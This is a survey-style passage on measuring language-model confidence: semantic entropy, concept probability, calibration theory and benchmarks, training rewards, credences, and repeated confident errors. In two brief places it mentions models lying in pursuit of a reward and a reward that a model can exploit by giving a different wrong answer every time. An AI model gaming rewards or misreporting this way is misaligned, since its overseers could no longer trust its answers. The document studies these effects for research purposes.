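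A judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking of confidence scores. Judges with nearly the same F1 produced quite different rankings, even when F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking whether a judge produces the same ranking as human marking, not just whether it agrees with people about individual answers. A small human-marked sample was enough to tell good judges from bad ones. It is less adequate for ranking confidence scores, because with 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05.

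### The 2024 evaluation of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of grouped sampling in *Nature* in 2024. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and elementary mathematics), using 400 questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The models answered in full sentences. Some of the datasets come with passages, which the researchers left out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

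| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and naive entropy use the same ten replies, so the gap of about 0.10 between them is good evidence that grouping by meaning helped on these models and questions. Semantic entropy's averages also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues expected that it might match semantic entropy on very capable models.

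The results on their biographies were less one-sided. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, but P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the claims left after the system rejected the 20% with the lowest confidence.

These experiments measured only discrimination. They support using semantic entropy to rank questions by risk, but they don't test whether answers with a concept probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

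### Benchmarks from 2026

Later comparisons have been much less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code and software tool use. All methods scored the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini marked, and the sampling methods shared the same five extra replies. The table shows the average AUROC for question answering, on a 100-point scale. SelfCheck-NLI uses an entailment classifier to check whether the sampled replies contradict the answer being scored.

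| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Length-normalised entropy, no grouping | 66.1 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | 73.7 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

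Semantic entropy came last of these six for all four models. It did worse than entropy without grouping, the reverse of the *Nature* result. Perplexity, which needs no extra replies, beat it by 5 to 13 points.

The benchmark's setup differs from the earlier one in ways that could make semantic entropy perform worse, although the benchmark didn't isolate the cause of the reversal. It used five replies instead of ten. Two of the eight question-answering datasets are multiple choice, where there are few wordings to merge. Semantic entropy also gives one score to the whole question, while perplexity and SelfCheck-NLI score the answer that GPT-4o-mini graded.

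The weakest results came from mathematics, and the way replies were grouped may explain them. Semantic entropy scored 50.9 and 51.6 with the two Llama models, which is close to guessing, while word overlap between the same five replies scored 74.7 and 68.8. The models wrote out their reasoning on these problems, so if the entailment classifier compared whole solutions, it may have put nearly every one in its own group. The benchmark doesn't include a concept probability computed over the extracted final answers.

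SAPLMA leads, but unlike semantic entropy, it has to be trained on marked answers. Li and colleagues set aside 60% of each dataset for training, so probes like SAPLMA learned from answers to the same kind of questions they were tested on. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

No family of methods did best in every case. For example, semantic entropy beat perplexity on code generation for three of the four models. Methods that need repeated generation consistently used the most compute, but on question answering they were often no more accurate than the others.

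Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about sampling in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. They compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 models, and assessed both calibration and ranking. Deg and EigV, two methods based on the similarity between every pair of replies, did best overall. Deg measures how similar the replies are on average, and EigV estimates how many separate meanings they contain without assigning each reply to a single group. Results varied with the task and whether the models wrote out their reasoning.

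The two benchmarks suggest that agreement between samples is informative, but that hard grouping followed by entropy can be a poor way to use it. Deg and EigV don't estimate a concept probability, so their success doesn't necessarily mean that concept probability would also do well.

Ilia and Aziz's study comes closest to testing concept probability against human marks. One of its seven scores, semantic confidence, is the share of ten sampled replies that don't contradict the answer shown. On TriviaQA, semantic confidence had the highest AUROC of the seven for both Qwen models (0.82 and 0.73) and the lowest for both Llama models (0.69 and 0.67).

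## When does concept probability match accuracy, and why?

Most of the tests in the previous section measured how well a score ranks answers. The score's calibration depends mainly on how the model was trained and whether it reasons before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues (November 2025; ICLR 2026) found that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, although they aren't trained for this. Instruction-tuned models are often overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning can make base models underconfident. The paper also proposes a theory to explain these results.

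### Why miscalibration raises the training loss

A base model learns by lowering its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on a large group of questions the top concept has probability 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top concept by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3, lowers the top concept's probability to 0.6 and raises the other answers' total to 0.4.

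On the questions where the top concept is right, the correct text has lost probability, so the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154 nats. On the others the correct text has gained probability, so the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023 nats per question

The wording of the correct answer doesn't matter, because the probability of every string in a concept changes by the same factor. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on this loss should already have made such an easy improvement. If no improvement of this kind remains, the model's confidence must match its accuracy.

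### The equivalence theorem

The general form of the adjustment uses a function τ, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence q. The new probability of a string s is

p̃(s | x) = p(s | x) × e^τ(q) / Z if s is in the top concept, and p(s | x) / Z otherwise

where Z = 1 − q + q e^τ(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44.

The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this form lowers its average loss on them. A short calculation shows why. Take all the questions with confidence q, and let a be the share on which the top concept is right. The adjustment changes their average loss by

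ln(1 − q + q e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is q − a. The slope is positive if the model is overconfident, so a small negative τ lowers the loss, and negative if the model is underconfident, so a small positive τ lowers it. If q equals a, the slope is zero, and no τ lowers the loss because the curve is convex.

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments would bring almost no improvement. Both versions hold for any model and any grouping function, however the model was trained, but they cover only the confidence in the top concept. Calibrating the probabilities of all concepts at once would involve a much larger family of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a model to learn.

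### Predicting the answer before writing it

A language model can't change the probability of a whole concept directly, but has to adjust its token probabilities from the first token on. Let g(t) be the probability that the reply will end up in the top concept if the next token is t. The adjusted probability of t is then proportional to

p(t | x, text so far) × (1 + (e^τ − 1) g(t))

Suppose the top concept is Paris, with probability 0.7, and this probability must fall to 0.6. If the first token is "Paris", the answer is settled and g is 1. If it is "London", g is 0. If it is "The", the answer is still open and g is 0.7. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" falls by a factor of 6/7, the probability of "London" rises by a factor of 4/3, and the probability of "The" stays the same. Replies that begin with "The" are adjusted later, when the model reaches the name of the city.

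To make this adjustment, the model must predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. This prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France, but for a long mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

The full argument has three steps, and only the last has a complete proof.

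| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution over concepts, it can easily learn the adjustments | A proof that a small circuit can compute the adjustments from these predictions, but not that training would find it |
| Training leaves no easily learned adjustment that would still lower the loss | An assumption, with a proof of a related but weaker result |
| If no such adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | The equivalence theorem |

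The weaker result in the middle row comes from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2024). Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then after minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks, those adjustments would barely reduce the loss further. This result is about what networks can represent, and real training may not reach the minimum.

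The overall claim is therefore a conjecture that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among concepts. The conjecture also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, so miscalibration there wouldn't be evidence against the theory. To be calibrated on trivia and algebra separately, a model must also be able to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is easy.

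The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training after the log loss on new images starts to rise, because they care about accuracy. Developers of language models watch this loss and stop before it rises.

### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The researchers put five worked examples in each prompt and drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1. They told the models to answer with a word or phrase in some evaluations and with a full sentence in others. On the mathematics problems, they also tested a third format, step-by-step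 reasoning.

| Model and style of reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Well calibrated in nearly all evaluations |
| Base, full sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all evaluations |
| Base, step by step | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

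The good results for full sentences matter most for concept probability, because sentences split an answer's probability among many wordings.

Model size had little effect on calibration in base models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error didn't correlate with accuracy. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its answers are also more divided, so its confidence is lower too. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probability of a single token.

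Filtering out long replies may have affected the mathematics results. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore dropped any reply to the one-word prompts that had more than 15 characters before its first line break. This separates direct answers from reasoning, but the calibration figures then describe only the replies that remained.

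### Why reasoning can make a model underconfident

Underconfidence is surprising because language models are usually criticized for overconfidence. It arises because confidence comes from the share of replies that give the most common answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is right.

Suppose a base model writes 50 solutions to a problem. Thirty reach the right answer, 12, and the other twenty contain different mistakes that lead to many different numbers. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. If most problems look like this, the most common answer is right nearly every time while the average confidence stays near 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K.

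On such problems, 0.6 is a good estimate of the chance that a randomly picked solution is right, but it greatly underestimates the chance that the majority-vote answer is right.

The training loss doesn't correct this. To raise its confidence in 12, the model would have to give more probability to solutions that end in 12 from the first token on, but at that point it can't predict which answer a solution will reach. The same base models were well calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately, without reasoning first. Reasoning lets a model reach answers it couldn't have predicted at the start, which is why it helps and also why it breaks the mechanism that keeps the model calibrated.

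### Why instruction tuning can make a model overconfident

Much instruction tuning replaces the log loss with a reward, and a reward has a different optimum. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives the example of a group of problems that a model can't yet tell apart, where the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. If the model answers A with probability q and B otherwise, and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

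0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

Expected accuracy is 0.58 when q is 0.7 and 0.70 when q is 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. Its confidence is then 1 and its accuracy 0.7. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when q is 0.7. Always answering A doesn't even improve a majority vote, which picks A whether q is 0.7 or 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example replies and still uses the log loss. The third had the same fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of replies that raters preferred relative to those they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

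This supports the theory, because calibration got much worse at the step where training stopped using the log loss, but the evidence comes from only one family of models. In the ICLR version of their abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues say that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration, whereas in the earlier version they referred to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. The Mistral comparison suggests that the training objective matters more than whether the model learns to follow instructions.

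### Predicting calibration without an answer key

The theory can be tested in a more direct way: find out whether a model can predict its own answers, then see whether it is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K:

1. Sample 50 replies to each question and extract the final answers.
2. Add a small set of trainable weights to the model, a technique called LoRA.
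3. Train these weights so that the model, given only the question, produces the extracted answers in the same proportions.
4. On 2,000 questions left out of training, measure how far the predicted proportions are from the real ones.

The measure in the last step is the log loss of the predictions minus the semantic entropy of the original model. This gap is zero when the predictions match the original model's probabilities exactly. For example, the first Paris model gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1. If the trained version predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the log loss is −(0.9 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.362 nats and the semantic entropy is 0.325 nats, so the gap is 0.037 nats.

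Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. None of these steps uses the correct answers, so in principle a developer could identify where a model is likely to be calibrated without grading its answers.

The evidence consists of 15 points, one for each of five models in three styles of reply. The five step-by-step points all had large gaps and large calibration errors, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between reasoning and direct answers. That difference doesn't as easily explain why the smallest model also had a large gap and a large calibration error when it answered in full sentences without reasoning. This result is also an exception to the rule that size doesn't matter, and the theory accounts for it.

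### Fitting one temperature

Lamb and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, and no models that had only been pretrained. They report that "base" models are poorly calibrated, but they use "base" to mean an instruction-tuned model at temperature 1, before any correction. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Nakkiran and colleagues, and are consistent with the finding that instruction tuning often causes overconfidence.

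To correct this, they fitted a single temperature for each model and dataset. They chose the temperature that minimised a loss on the tokens of the reference answers to about 60,000 questions. They tried the log loss and a variant that also spreads out the probabilities wherever the model's top token is wrong, and chose between settings by their Brier scores on 2,000 further questions. They then sampled ten replies to each of 2,000 test questions at the chosen temperature.

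The table shows the calibration error of the counting estimate.

| Dataset and model | Fitted temperature | Error at 1 | Error at 0.5 | Error at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
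| Natural Questions, Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD, Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

Discrimination also improved. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.766 at temperature 1, 0.834 at 0.5 and 0.853 at the fitted temperature (see the previous section).

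All nine fitted temperatures are above 1, as one would expect if the models' probabilities were too concentrated. However, the variant of the log loss also favours higher temperatures by design. According to the theory, a base model should need little such correction, because rescaling all its token probabilities is easy and training should already have done it.

For all three models, the error on TriviaQA and Natural Questions was much smaller at temperature 0.5 than at 1. This is puzzling, because a lower temperature normally concentrates probability and so should make an overconfident model more so. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the error was nearly the same at 0.5 and 1.18 but almost three times as large at 1. Lamb and colleagues don't explain this. Temperature alone is unlikely to produce such a pattern, so the runs at temperature 1 may have differed in some other way, and the improvement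 from 1 to the fitted temperature may look larger than it is. Comparing the fitted temperature with 0.5 is safer, and on Natural Questions the fitted temperature still gave a smaller error for every model.

Fitting a temperature didn't improve calibration on SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and were already close to calibrated. It clearly increased Mistral's calibration error. But it did help separate right from wrong answers on SQuAD, where the AUROC of Qwen's top-concept confidence rose from 0.534 at temperature 1 to 0.726 at the fitted temperature.

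More flexible corrections did worse than a single temperature. One of them, which predicts a separate temperature for each token, had a calibration error of 0.204 for Qwen on TriviaQA, compared with 0.080 for a single temperature. This method often reached a training loss near zero but still gave worse confidence scores. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible methods fit common filler words, which make up most of the text but hardly affect the answer.

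Fitting a temperature requires thousands of questions with known answers, and the fitted value may not work for other questions, since the best value for each model differed from one dataset to another. The corrected confidence also describes only a model that samples at the new temperature.

### Reasoning models

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers. They find that the changes that would raise accuracy conflict with those that would lower calibration error. The example with answers A and B shows how this can happen. When q = 0.7, the reward pushes q up, but calibration requires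 it to stay at 0.7.

The largest study of reasoned answers seems to show the opposite. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in science. They drew ten responses per prompt, and the average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. For instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the share of responses that reached the same final answer was well calibrated, but the confidence percentages the models stated and scores based on token probabilities were not.

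This conflicts with the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, who report that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning break calibration. It doesn't refute their theory, which allows for calibration in such models but gives no reason to expect it. Part of the conflict may arise because the two studies measured different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option in a separate prompt, so the only possible conclusions were "correct" and "incorrect". Wrong conclusions therefore couldn't scatter over many values, which removes the main cause of underconfidence. On the arithmetic questions, however, they compared final numbers.

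The paper's main summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also weaker evidence than the word "calibrated" suggests. If accuracy were 0.8 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.9 at a confidence of 0.8, and so on in a straight line, the correlation would be 1 even though the confidences were too low. The paper also reports calibration plots and calibration errors, but it leaves base models out of this test because they couldn't follow the long tasks well enough, so it can't show whether instruction tuning made calibration better or worse.

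In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter itself, which helps explain why sampling several answers can work when token probabilities fail. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models differed by developer. The reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral narrowed to one option early, and their probabilities were just as extreme. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. The cause is unknown because the developers don't publish enough about their training.

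The probability of a letter after one line of reasoning is not a concept probability. If r stands for the reasoning, the concept probability is an average over everything the model might have written:

p(c | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(c | x, r), with the sum running over all possible reasoning r.

Suppose seven of ten reasoning traces lead to A and three lead to B, and at the end of each trace the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter that trace reached. Any single trace suggests near certainty, but the average probability of A over all ten is about 0.7.

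Sampling doesn't help if the traces nearly always agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve settings it tested, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that Müller and colleagues also used, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had the highest average agreement (0.89) and the lowest correlation (0.20). Its agreement was a severely overconfident measure of accuracy. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), which cites these results, the model was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed.

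The same paper reports that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent from one sample to the next, even when its weights stay the same. Base models on GSM8K had the opposite problem. Their errors were so scattered that the right answer won with a modest share. Question difficulty may explain part of the difference, since slips in easy arithmetic tend to be random, while a hard science question can lead many lines of reasoning to the same mistake.

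### Training that rewards disagreement among wrong answers

If rewards cause the problem, a different reward might repair it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, propose a method called Calibration with Semantic Reward, or CSR. For each training question the model writes eight replies. Let Q be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the share of the other seven replies that agree with it. The reward is

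Q + λ [Q r + (1 − Q)(1 − r)]

where λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Right replies earn more when they agree with the others, and wrong replies earn more when they don't.

Suppose four replies are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With λ = 1, each right reply gets a reward of 1 + 3/7 = 1.43, each of the three matching wrong replies gets 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, and the lone wrong reply gets 1. A reward for correctness alone would give all four wrong replies zero, so it would not discourage a repeated mistake any more than a lone one.

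Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which need facts from more than one source. They tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and three other datasets. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with calibration error first and AUROC second.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.186, 0.767 | 0.108, 0.834 |
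| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.258, 0.782 | 0.111, 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.206, 0.748 | 0.130, 0.805 |

CSR clearly improved both measures for all three models, and its average accuracy stayed within 0.02 of that from training on correctness alone. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration slightly worse for two models and left it unchanged for the third. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so most of the damage to calibration may have happened earlier.

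The confidence score here is e^(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy, rather than top-concept confidence. The score is 0.72 for concept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it can never exceed the top concept's probability, so the table doesn't directly show that top-concept confidence became calibrated. Yu and colleagues also tried four other scores based on sampled replies, none of which was the top concept's share, and CSR did better than both alternatives in 23 of 24 comparisons.

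When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness part of the reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, because a model can earn the rest of the reward by giving a different wrong answer every time. Some of this incentive remains in the full method. With λ at 1.2, if one of eight replies is right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the right reply earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1.2. This may be one reason CSR raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 0.19 to only 0.27, while the correctness reward raised it to 0.31.

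CSR also doesn't reward the model for dividing its replies between two plausible answers in proportion to their chances of being right. In the example where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, replies of A and B both earn an average agreement reward of q when A is right and 1 − q when B is right. The overall average is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), the same as the reward for correctness, so the model again does best by always answering A. The measured gains probably come from questions the model can identify as hard, where it learns to vary its wrong answers.

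*Beyond Sharpening* proposes rewarding the whole distribution of answers with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by giving its true probabilities. With a logarithmic rule, the average score in the same example is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. The model would keep answering B in three samples out of ten, so it would still have correct solutions to learn from once it could tell the two kinds of problem apart.

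## What does a high concept probability not show?

Training can bring a model's concept probabilities closer to its accuracy, but how often a model gives an answer and how likely that answer is to be right are still different quantities. The sentence "the model gives Paris 0.9" can mean any of three things:

- Frequency: with this prompt and these settings, the model would answer Paris in nine runs out of ten.
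- Belief: the model is 90% sure that the answer is Paris.
- Correctness: there is a 90% chance that Paris is the right answer.

Concept probability is how often a model gives answers with a particular meaning, so a high value does not by itself show that the answer is correct. It can be read as the chance of being correct only if the model is well calibrated on graded questions and the new question resembles them, with nothing known that sets it apart. Suppose an answer has a concept probability of 90%. Someone who knows that the question touches on a popular misconception has reason to put the chance that the answer is correct below 90%, even if the model is well calibrated overall.

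The frequency of a model's answers reflects its degrees of belief only if the model has internal states that work like degrees of belief and the frequency tracks those states. Good calibration does not establish either condition. A table that listed past accuracy on each type of question would be well calibrated, but it would have no beliefs about the answers.

### Do language models have degrees of belief?

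Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that the models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if the models do have credences, current methods may fail to measure them.

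One argument for the literal reading is that many researchers want models to be honest about their own internal states. These researchers need to distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person.

The best evidence that credences exist comes from probes, which can use a model's hidden states to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The hidden states therefore carry information about truth. But Keeling and Street note that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. A model could also represent statements as simply true or false, without degrees in between.

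Suppose a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs. This does not show that the model is 95% sure, because the count also depends on the temperature and any token filters, which the user chooses. Changing these settings does not change the model's weights, so it should not change any degree of confidence stored in them.

Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this problem by sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without filtering out any tokens. They still see no reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal credences. Human behaviour gives some reason for doubt. A person who is 90% sure the answer is Paris and wants to be right will say Paris every time, rather than 90% of the time.

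They also consider a rule that closely matches concept probability. Under this rule, the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is the total probability it gives to "Yes" and its synonyms when asked whether he did. Suppose "Yes" and its synonyms get 0.70, "No" and its synonyms 0.10, "unsure" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. The credences that he did and didn't direct the film add up to 0.80, although they should add up to 1. Dividing by 0.80 raises the credence in "Yes" to 0.875 but discards the probability of "unsure", which also seems relevant. Rewording the question may also change the figures.

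These objections apply to the belief reading but not to the frequency reading. If "Yes" and its synonyms together have probability 0.70, the model outputs one of them in 70% of runs, whatever the other replies mean.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) is more favorable to tying credences to next-token probabilities, as a first step towards asking whether a model's degrees of belief should be coherent. But it finds that one simple definition gives credences that are too low, and that the constraints added to correct this also slightly change the model or the text it is predicting. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. A representation could meet them whether or not it matched the model's answer frequencies.

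The most sceptical position is that of Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), who argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a sampled "Paris" expresses no belief. Concept probability could still be calculated, because a grouping rule only needs to sort strings by what readers take them to mean.

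A user deciding whether to rely on an answer can leave the question of belief open, because marked questions can test correctness directly.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model has learned the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When asked which human structure can be seen from there, it names the wall in 98 of 100 runs. The concept probability of 0.98 accurately reflects how often the model gives this answer, but the answer is wrong. Drawing more samples would only make the probability estimate more precise.

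Farquhar and colleagues state this limit in their *Nature* paper. Their method is meant to detect confabulations, which are errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

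The paper also argued that confabulations were a principal category of error, because semantic entropy had outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This argument was indirect and concerned models from 2023. Later studies have counted repeated errors directly.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

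They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
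| The same, plus a probe on another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors almost entirely because of how they are defined. These errors are unanimous, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 80% of right answers are also unanimous and the rest are not, the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The other methods also do worse, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Feeding the answer to a second model and adding a probe on that model's hidden states helped, plausibly because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

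Newer models may share more of their errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how consistent the answers were. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those, every variant produced the same wrong answer.

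Agreement is still of some use. By the paper's counts, highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for other answers. Most errors still fell in the consistent group because it contained 90% of all answers. The study measured agreement across reworded prompts, a harder test than repeating one prompt, so its figures are not concept probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues found that the two models shared 159 consistent errors on the items both answered. If the models had failed independently, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind. Some overlap is expected, because hard questions are hard for both models and multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, but it still makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

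*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested frontier models five times on each of 1,037 practice questions for the American law school entrance exam. The models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions. When they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer every time. Using the majority answer raised GPT-5's score by only 18 questions.

gpt-4.1 was often wrong on GPQA's science questions despite high agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also checked whether these confident errors recurred when different people ran the test with their own prompts. On 28% of the questions, every run had at least 80% agreement and at most 30% correct answers, though each question had only 2.5 runs on average. Some of the agreement arose because the model favoured certain option positions regardless of content.

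Reasoning makes a model wrong less often, but its wrong answers are more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model when reasoning was on. It rose in all ten such comparisons. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Disagreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore less likely to reveal its errors.

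A confident error doesn't always mean that the model lacks the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that models with 7 to 27 billion parameters reliably answered correctly. When the same questions followed a short passage, such as a child's request for help with a school project, some answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had certainty above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers. A high concept probability under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model would give the same answer in another context. A related study, *HACK* (2025), found even more of these confident errors when it computed semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 instead of 1, as expected, because a lower temperature concentrates probability.

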